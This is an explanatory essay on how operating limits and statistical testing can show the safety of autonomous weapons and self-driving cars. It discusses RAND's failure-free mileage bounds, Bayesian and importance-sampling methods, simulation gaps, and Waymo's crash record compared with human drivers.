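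An area limit becomes less reliable the longer a drone flies without satellite navigation. The drone can estimate its position by adding up its measured accelerations, but a constant measurement error β grows into a position error of about βt²/2 after time t. With an error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, the drone is off by 18 m after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten. It can compensate by staying further inside the boundary as the error grows, but eventually no permitted area is left. Better instruments drift more slowly but cost more. A camera that matches the ground to stored pictures can correct the drift, but then the limit depends on recognizing the ground, which smoke or snow can prevent. False satellite signals are more dangerous than jamming, because the drone may cross the boundary without any sign that something is wrong.

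A time limit can partly replace a map-based limit, though it bounds the area only crudely. A drone that flies at no more than 30 m/s relative to the ground and shuts down after ten minutes can't get further than 18 km from its launch point, even if someone interferes with its navigation.

Limits on targets depend from the start on the weapon's ability to recognise them. Some targets are easy to recognise. For example, a weapon that homes in on a certain type of military radar needs only a receiver. A tank is harder to recognise. A requirement that no civilians be present raises the same problem as a closed lane does for a self-driving car, because conditions change from minute to minute and nobody can map them in advance. The weapon has to detect whether civilians are present or rely on what someone knew before launch.

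### Whether such limits are enough

Supporters of limits can answer that a commander doesn't need the machine to recognise civilians if the other limits are tight. Suppose people enter an area at random, on average once every ten hours, and the commander has just confirmed that it is empty. The chance that someone arrives is under 2% within ten minutes, but 45% within six hours. With a short time limit and a small area, the commander's judgement is still valid when the weapon strikes. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles for a few minutes on the open sea is a good example, since almost nothing harmless approaches a warship the way a missile does. In this case, limits on time, area and target provide most of the protection one could ask for, and people can check them beforehand.

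Critics can reply that such cases are the easy ones. In a town, people may arrive every few minutes, and a truck carrying ammunition can look like one carrying flour. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target but looks much the same to a sensor, which is one reason the Red Cross wants to rule out autonomous attacks on people altogether. The radar receiver can identify the right type of radar but cannot detect a hospital next door. An opponent will also look for the system's operating limits and exploit them, whereas road crews place cones so that drivers will see them.

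When a weapon can no longer confirm that it is within its limits, it can usually call off the attack, make its warhead safe and come down, which is an advantage over a robotaxi on a freeway. But an enemy can then disarm it with a jammer. Armed forces will be tempted to let it continue when its position is uncertain, especially in the battles they bought it for. Waymo lost some fares when it gave up freeways, but a unit that loses its weapons at the edge of their domain may lose the battle. A limit that depends on the weapon calling off its attack therefore needs to be built in where commanders can't easily switch it off.

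Supporters are right that simple limits on time, number of engagements and approximate area can keep civilians out of danger during short engagements in empty places. These limits can work even under jamming. Critics are right that they are not enough in towns or on long missions. There, any limit depends on how reliably the weapon recognises what is in front of it, so testers need to measure how often recognition fails.

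## How much failure-free testing proves

A self-driving car that has driven a million miles without killing anyone could still be far more dangerous than a human driver. There is about one death per 92 million miles driven on American roads, so a car with ten times that death rate would still drive its first million miles without a death about 90% of the time. A clean record does rule out very high death rates.

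Suppose a car causes λ deaths per mile on average, and each mile carries the same small risk whatever happened on the others. The chance of no death in n miles is then (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when

λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, or λ ≈ 3/n.

A car with a death rate above 3/n per mile would have less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a death, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate. The same bound applies to other kinds of trials, so a missile that hits its target in all of 20 test firings could still miss one time in seven. The probability that the true death rate is below the bound also depends on how safe the car seemed before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

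### RAND's mileages

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this rule to American traffic in *Driving to safety*, a study from the US research institute RAND. The death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles without a death.

That test shows only that the car is probably no worse than the average driver. Measuring its death rate takes much longer, because the test must run until enough deaths have occurred. A count of x deaths has a relative error of about 1.96/√x at 95% confidence, so an estimate to within 20% needs 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the car is really 20% safer than people, a test of 5 billion miles has only an even chance of showing any improvement, and an 80% chance requires 11 billion miles.

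Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same tests need far fewer miles:

| Aim of the test, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so the rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
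| Show a true 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles have to be free of deaths. If one person dies, the test has to be long enough that a car at the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of causing at most one death. That chance is e^(−m)(1 + m), where m = λn is the expected number of deaths, and it falls to 5% at m = 4.74. Dividing m by the human rate gives about 435 million miles. With two deaths, m has to reach 6.30, or 578 million miles.

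The tester also has to decide the test's length in advance. Suppose a developer plans to stop at 275 million miles if nobody has died, but extends the test to 435 million after one death. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets a second chance.

### What a large fleet changes

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. It would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need 12.5 years for the easiest of the three tests on deaths. The other two would take about 400 and 500 years.

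Fleets now drive more than RAND assumed. The insurers' research institute IIHS reports that Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, about as many as RAND's hypothetical fleet would drive in a year. Waymo had driven over 220 million miles without a driver by the end of March 2026. By June it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), a pace that would cover 275 million miles in about 69 weeks.

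One company can therefore now collect the miles for RAND's easiest test while running an ordinary service. The harder tests are still impractical, since 11 billion miles would take the same fleet about 55 years. More miles also don't solve the problem that worried Kalra and Paddock most, how to demonstrate safety before the public uses the cars. Waymo collects its miles by carrying passengers among other road users, so people bear the risk while the evidence builds up, and a new company would have to start with no miles.

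The human benchmark also changes over time. The US traffic death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.20 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, the easiest test needs 250 million miles. Kalra and Paddock point out that all their figures are too low because they treat the human rate as exactly known.

### Very high reliability

The general argument is older than self-driving cars. By the 3/n rule, showing that an aircraft system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours of failure-free testing. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long a tester would wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The wait averages 1.1 million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies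 running at once.

Engineers had hoped to avoid this by extrapolating. As programmers find and fix bugs, the program fails less often, and a reliability growth model extends that trend to predict the final failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose chance of failing on each input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over its first six fixes. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Such models can still help plan further testing, as Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) concluded in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* after fitting them to 51 months of Waymo data on how often human drivers took over.

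Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If someone knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. Someone who believes after such a test that the program will probably run for a million hours must have believed it almost as strongly before the test.

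Fixing bugs improves reliability less and less, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

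These arguments apply less strongly to cars, because human drivers set a much lower safety standard than aviation does. At an average of 25 mph, human driving causes about one death every 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times the rate that aviation allows for catastrophic failures. A large fleet can drive enough miles to show that it meets this lower standard. But a developer who wants to show that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers would need 27.5 billion miles without a death, and would face the same problem as aviation.

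### Adding what one knew beforehand

The 3/n rule uses only the number of failure-free miles. An assessor may also know that the car has a simple, verified monitor that can stop it, or that it passed demanding tests on a track. With Bayesian methods, the assessor uses such evidence to form a prior belief about the failure rate, then updates it as results come in.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The method then assumes the least favourable case for the other 10%, a car only just worse than a human driver.

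Before the test, the odds are 9 to 1 that the car is the very safe one, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The very safe car would almost always complete n miles without a death. The other car, which has the human death rate λ, would do so with probability e^(−λn). A test without deaths therefore multiplies the odds by about e^(λn). Raising the odds to 19 to 1 requires a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence that the car is very safe, the odds have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

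A single death can reverse the conservative method's advantage. Suppose the aim is to show a rate of at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, and one person has died. A standard Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all death rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method with 90% prior confidence requires 3.9 billion. The conservative method has to allow for the possibility that the assessor initially believed the car was almost perfect, and a death makes that very hard to believe.

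The prior belief alone reduces the failure-free miles required by 206 million, so it needs as much scrutiny as the test. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming very low accident rates are often wrong. Littlewood and Strigini had earlier found that combining a developer's good track record with a long failure-free test raises confidence only a little, unless the assessor was already confident. The Bayesian approach is still better than ignoring what engineers know about a car, because it states the belief as a number that others can challenge. It helps most when the belief rests on a part that someone can verify, such as a simple monitor.

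### After an update

All of these calculations assume that the tested car is the same as the one people will use. Developers change their software often, partly because testing reveals faults. Suppose a company that drives 4 million miles a week updates its software every six weeks. Each version then drives 24 million miles, and even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate is 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate.

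*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows test results to support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested, and calls for some road testing of every version. Littlewood and Strigini explain why: a bad fix can add a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system.

However, discarding all earlier miles after a small change would be wasteful. Developers argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, so the old record still counts. They can support this by replaying recorded drives with the new software or by keeping the safety monitor unchanged. Regulators accept similar reasoning in other fields, as when the US Food and Drug Administration looks for "substantial equivalence" to an existing product.

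Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a new version must drive under this argument. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million failure-free miles, enough for 95% confidence that it is no worse than a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the new version needs no road miles at all. With 99% certainty it needs 19 million, and with 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than 69 million because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the old version, and only part of it carries over to the new one.

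Comparing test scores can make an assessor fairly sure that an update is harmless, but 99% confidence is hard to reach. The closed-lane incidents that followed Waymo's November fix show how poorly a developer can predict what a change will do on the road, though they don't show that the update made the cars worse.

### Different roads and shared faults

A change of surroundings weakens old evidence in the same way. If a car drives 275 million miles without a death, but only 1% of those miles (2.75 million) are on wet roads, the upper bound for wet roads alone is about 109 deaths per 100 million miles, 100 times the human average.

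Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that switches from winter to summer driving in the same city with the same software. In their example, difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. When the claim is that the car fails in at most one situation in 1,000, a thousand failure-free winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less because it can't remove the assessor's 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

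The calculations also assume that failures are independent. Waymo's clusters of closed-lane incidents suggest that this is doubtful for cars that run the same software. If a shared fault caused deaths in groups of three, fatal events would be a third as frequent for the same death rate, and a test would need 825 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to support the same bound on that rate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors don't need to assume independence. Assessors who drop the assumption still have to judge how strongly failures cluster.

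### Making rare dangers common

Almost all driving is uneventful, so a tester learns little from most miles. A simulator can skip to the dangerous moments without putting anyone at risk.

The most direct method is to search for failures. A program changes the weather, the traffic or the road and keeps the changes that bring the car closer to failure. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a learning program found that dense fog disabled the simulated car's perception, so the car stopped in the middle of a drive. Engineers can then fix the fault, but the search doesn't show how often the car would fail in normal use, because it is designed to pick unusual conditions.

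Importance sampling recovers that frequency by making dangerous events more common in simulation than they really are, then giving each crash less weight to compensate. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one drive in 10,000, and the self-driving car crashes in 1% of those cases. The true rate of these crashes is one in a million drives, so 100,000 ordinary drives would probably produce none. If the simulator makes a car cut in on half of all drives, the same number of drives produces about 500 crashes. Cut-ins are now 5,000 times too common, so each crash counts as 1/5,000. The weighted total is 0.1 crashes in 100,000 drives, which is again one in a million, but the estimate is now based on about 500 crashes.

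In general, if P(x) is the probability of a drive x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator, the estimate is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all simulated drives that end in a crash.

Choosing q is difficult because a drive contains thousands of small decisions by other cars. A poor q gives a few crashes such large weights that the estimate becomes useless.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make this choice. The other cars in their simulator normally drive as people do in recorded traffic. At certain moments, the car in the most critical position may make a hostile move, such as cutting in or braking, and the network sets the probability of that move. Ordinary training failed because crashes were so rare that the network had almost nothing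 to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments when no crash was near and joined up the rest. In one highway setting, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% would have taken 190 million short drives in ordinary traffic. With the trained traffic, it took 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, but after weighting, the estimated rates for each type of crash agreed with those from ordinary traffic.

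The team then drove a real Lincoln sedan, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. The surrounding cars were virtual, so a crash damaged nothing. The team reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that testing in ordinary traffic would have taken more than 20 million drives on each. This is a large and useful gain, but the tests counted collisions between cars regardless of severity, and the virtual traffic varied mainly in how other vehicles moved and how the road was laid out. Feng and colleagues left weather and many other conditions for later work.

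### What the simulator leaves out

Importance sampling can make an event more common only if the simulator can produce it. If the simulator's makers never included a police car weaving across the lanes, P(x) is zero for every drive with one, and even a billion simulated drives will not reveal a crash in that situation. Running the simulator for longer makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still applies only to the simulated world. Prebet and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem on their simulated highway, where other cars braked hard so rarely that a dangerous network looked safe for a thousand drives.

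Developers can reply that they rebuild their simulations from recorded drives, so the simulations keep gaining events that nobody had thought of. This is a good answer for events their cars have already encountered, but a weaker one for very rare events and for unnoticed differences between simulated and real sensors.

Research on how well simulation predicts real driving is extensive but seldom measures collisions and near misses, the outcomes that matter most for safety. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies. More than half compared simulated results directly with real ones, but they mostly compared camera images, detected objects or the car's speed and path. Only 34 reported safety outcomes. Earlier experiments cited in the review found that failures in simulation carry over only partly to the physical vehicle,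 and that two simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system. Engineers can become overconfident if a simulator is easier than real driving, or spend time on problems that don't exist if it produces unrealistic faults.

The type of simulation also matters. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) tested two driving systems on a small physical vehicle and its digital copy. Pure software tests and tests that put the physical vehicle in a virtual world both left out important aspects of real motion and sensing. Adding virtual objects to real sensor data made perception more realistic. The tests were indoors and used a small vehicle, so they are only a rough guide to cars on public roads.

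For everyday driving, simulation can predict the results of road tests well enough to save a great deal of road testing. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the chip maker NVIDIA, ran the same situations on the road and in simulation and measured the correlation ρ between the two results. It then used many simulated runs to correct the average from a few road tests. With enough simulated runs, this method needs only about 1 − ρ² times as many road tests. A correlation of 0.9, for example, would cut the number to about a fifth. In experiments on driving and on a four-legged robot, the method consistently reduced the uncertainty of the estimate.

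The method doesn't require an accurate simulator, because the road tests show how far the simulator's results can be trusted. If the correlation is poor, the tester saves no road testing. But the tester has to measure the correlation on real examples of the event in question, and Luo and colleagues don't address rare events. A fleet brakes hard often enough to provide thousands of pairs, while fatal crashes are too rare to provide more than a handful, so the method can't yet reduce the 275 million miles.

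## What testing self-driving cars took and what it found

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance required by the easiest of RAND's tests on deaths. Google started the project in 2009, but the cars drove nearly all of those miles in the last three years.

### Promised dates and actual ones

Developers expected to finish much sooner than they did. Waymo began its first public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

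| Developer | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google | In 2012, cars for ordinary people within five years | Public driverless rides in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford | In 2016, a driverless ride-hailing fleet in 2021 | Closed its developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| General Motors (Cruise) | In 2017, robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Public rides in San Francisco in 2022, robotaxi work ended in 2024 |
| Waymo | In 2018, up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of the start of production | About 4,500 cars in late 2026 |
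| Tesla | In 2019, a million robotaxis in 2020 | First paying passengers in 2025, with an employee in the car |

In 2018, Waymo talked about providing perhaps a million trips a day. In September 2026, it provided about 51,000 a day in California, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

According to court filings, Google spent $1.1 billion on self-driving cars from 2009 to 2015. Waymo then raised more than $11 billion from its parent company and outside investors between 2020 and 2024, and another $16 billion in February 2026. General Motors spent over $10 billion on Cruise before giving up, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving divisions in 2020 and 2021.

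Waymo's staff first acted out difficult situations on a closed course at a former air force base in California. The cars then drove on public roads with a trained operator who could take over. When an operator did so, engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of such driving. In those miles, a Waymo car ran into the back of another vehicle only once, in a simulated collision after that vehicle had cut in and braked. The mileage was enough to detect moderate or large differences in how often minor collisions happen, but not severe ones.

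In a new city, Waymo still starts with a specialist on board, then offers driverless rides to employees, then opens them to the public, and adds freeways last.

### The death in Tempe

The second stage relies on the person at the wheel. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, reported on the crash in November 2019.

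The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was more than 100 m away and travelling at about 44 mph (almost 20 m/s). It needed about a third of that distance to stop. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

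The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, because false alarms had been making the cars brake unnecessarily. Without that delay, full braking at 6 m/s² would have roughly halved the impact speed. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo later ran 20 simulations with that system on, and it avoided the crash in 17 of them.

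That left the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one. The board named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. People tend to stop paying attention after watching a machine drive well for hours, so an operator is a poor fallback unless the company checks that the operator is still watching.

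### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes the strongest evidence of any developer. The table compares the number of crashes Waymo's driverless cars had in five metropolitan areas with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
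| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's figures come from the crash reports that the federal regulator, NHTSA, has required since 2021, and include crashes in which the other driver was at fault. For the human figures, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than collisions, because two human drivers who collide have each had a crash. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting collisions would nearly halve the human rate and leave Waymo's unchanged.

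The researchers also correct the number of injury crashes for the 32% that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. They make no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags. They also weight each part of a city by its share of Waymo's driving, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

Waymo's 95% intervals show how much chance could have affected the counts. Three serious crashes are compatible with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance. If the human figure of 58 is exact, the true reduction in serious crashes is between 85% and 99%. The range for injury crashes is narrower, from 79% to 85%, because the count is much larger.

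These intervals don't allow for errors in the benchmark, which matter more. San Francisco's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, and the city accounts for more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers. Waymo still had 73% fewer injury crashes than expected when San Francisco is excluded, which matters because the weighting may have made the city look too dangerous. Dropping the correction for unreported crashes as well leaves a reduction of about 60%. The estimated benefit therefore varies with the benchmark but remains large.

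Waymo limits its analysis to ordinary streets because it has too few freeway miles to compare. The expected counts equal the street benchmark multiplied by all 271.3 million miles, so any freeway miles in that total would make Waymo look slightly safer than it was, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile. These results don't show how safe the cars were on the roads from which California barred them in November.

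### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The category "serious injury or worse" includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. (Where Waymo couldn't obtain the police report in time, it marks the severity as unknown, so the number may rise.)

At least one person has died in a crash involving a driverless Waymo. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 1.75 per 100 million miles. The national rate is 1.20, though that includes freeways and country roads. So the miles alone can't show that Waymo causes fewer deaths than people do.

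Indirect evidence suggests that the fall in serious injuries extends to deaths. Both have similar causes, such as speeding and drunk driving, and the cars do not speed and have no driver who could be drunk. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they have the weaknesses of all simulations, but they support the finding that serious injuries fell.

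### Checks by journals, insurers and an independent institute

A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covers the first 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. Waymo's *New Study*, a summary of the paper, reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, largely because the cars detected other vehicles running red lights. There were 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, though that figure is based on a small number of events. The cars have now driven almost five times as far and the reduction is larger, so the early result wasn't due to chance.

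Peer reviewers check the method, but Waymo chose it. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes in its June update, thinks the method was designed with significant attention to the differences between the two kinds of data, and she counts the consistency across cities in its favour.

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. Claims also reflect responsibility more closely, because people claim against the party they blame. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the reductions were still 86% and 90% against drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems.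 However, the 92% figure is based on two claims where 26 were expected, so the true reduction could be as low as 72%.

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). They read the federal crash narratives from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

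The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and, from a small sample, 4% more in Austin. The San Francisco figure is surprising because Waymo claims its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90%. Police records in California leave out many crashes that only damage property (Waymo, 2025), which probably explains the difference. The missing crashes make human drivers there look safer than they are in a count of all crashes, but less so in a count of injury crashes.

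### Objections and replies

Average human crash rates include crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to know whether its cars improve on current driving, and the average is the right benchmark for that question. A careful, sober driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi would need a comparison with similar drivers, but nobody can calculate their crash rate because no one records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

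The cars may also drive in easier conditions. Quartz reports analysts' concern that they drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The benchmark accounts for much of this by using the same districts, but its traffic counts are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark would be too strict if the fleet does a larger share of its driving then than people do, and too lenient if it does a smaller share.

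Another objection is that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard, whereas a human-driven car always has someone inside who can get hurt. This must lower the injury count somewhat. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off fell by as much as injury crashes did. Crashes can also injure people outside the Waymo, so empty seats can't explain most of the difference.

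Critics also dislike the reliance on company data. Crash reports are compulsory, and anyone can download the ones that Waymo counts, but Waymo supplies its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can repeat the calculation but can't check the mileage. Under federal rules in force since June 2025, when a crash injures nobody and causes less than $1,000 of damage, companies must report it if their car hit another vehicle, but not if another vehicle hit theirs. No data on human drivers follow this rule, so Waymo has stopped comparing minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues read every crash narrative, a method they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

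Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former navy fighter pilot, argues that no company operates a truly self-driving car (Cummings, 2026, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*). She says all of them use remote staff who interpret scenes for the car or even drive it, so she rejects any claim that AI drives better than people. Waymo answers that its remote agents only give the car additional information in unusual situations, and that an outside audit found the programme in line with industry practice.

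Cummings is right that the crash figures measure the cars and remote staff together, and that nobody knows how the cars would do alone. But a remote agent who can answer a car's question about a blocked street can't brake in time when a driver runs a red light half a second later. Intersection crashes, where Waymo's advantage is greatest, are mostly this sudden. The software is therefore mostly responsible for avoiding them, even if the cars would get stuck more often without help.

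### Other operators

Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but neither company published the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. California's permit data allow a rough comparison for the early days in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. At that point, Waymo had driven about a million driverless miles in the city's pilot programme, and Cruise had driven about three quarters of a million in all. The crash counts include minor contacts.

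Results for freely available software are much worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a Michigan test track (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). It showed only 6 of 14 basic driving competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Waymo's record is therefore evidence about its own cars but very weak evidence about self-driving technology in general.

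### Do rear-end crashes show false detections?

Cummings sorted self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 by what had apparently gone wrong:

- Possible false detections accounted for 50%. The car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and the driver behind runs into it.
- Unexpected actions by others made up 33%, including the Cruise accident in San Francisco.
- Missed detections made up 10%, such as poles and gates that the car drove into.
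- Planning errors made up the remaining 7%. The car perceives the scene correctly and chooses a bad manoeuvre, for example around a cyclist.

The first category depends on an inference. Other vehicles rear-ended the self-driving cars in half of their crashes, while about 30% of human drivers' crashes are rear-end collisions. Cummings takes the difference as a sign that the cars brake for things that don't exist.

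However, a higher share of rear-end crashes doesn't imply a higher rate of them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo has 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers and gets rear-ended 40% less often. If human drivers have 100 police-reported crashes over some distance and are struck from behind in 30 of them, Waymo would have 32 crashes over the same distance and be struck from behind in 18. Its share would be 56%, higher than the one that worries Cummings, even though it is struck from behind less often than human drivers are.

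Waymo's own figures follow the same pattern. Front-to-rear collisions, whichever car was in front, make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected of human drivers, even though Waymo had 88 such collisions where 169 were expected. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash makes up a larger share of the total when its rate falls by less than the overall rate. Waymo had 91% fewer crashes in which its car ran into another, so the crashes that remain are mostly ones that other drivers cause.

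The classification also can't show whether the car braked for something that wasn't there, braked for a child, or was standing at a red light when a driver who was texting hit it from behind. Only the car's own records could show that. Cummings's 50% is better read as an upper limit on crashes of this kind that false detections caused.

Some evidence supports Cummings. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites earlier research in which automated cars were more vulnerable to rear-end collisions in self-driving mode than in conventional mode. Her data also include Cruise, which recalled its cars in 2024 to settle a federal investigation of unexpectedly hard braking. False detections do happen and cause crashes, but for Waymo, the share of its crashes that are rear-end collisions is not evidence that they happen often.

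### The school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. From August 2025, cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars driving past. In September a bystander in Atlanta filmed another Waymo car doing the same, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month.

Waymo updated its software in November and formally recalled 3,067 cars in December, declaring that the update was the remedy. The violations continued, and Wilson (2026) writes in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that the Austin school district reported 19 of them after the update. That figure is probably too high, because in its letter of November 2025 the district gave 19 as the total since August, including at least five after Waymo had changed the software. Even five would mean that the first fix was incomplete.

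In one later case, the car signaled for remote assistance, and an operator in Michigan misidentified the school bus. Remote assistance makes the cars safer in many situations, but here it contributed to the violation.

Waymo says it has had no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because citations depend on someone recording the car and schools close for much of the summer. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the remedy works, and it can demand further action if it finds the remedy inadequate. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while children get on and off buses, but Waymo declined. Such a limit requires only a clock and a map, and it would have protected the children while engineers worked on the software.

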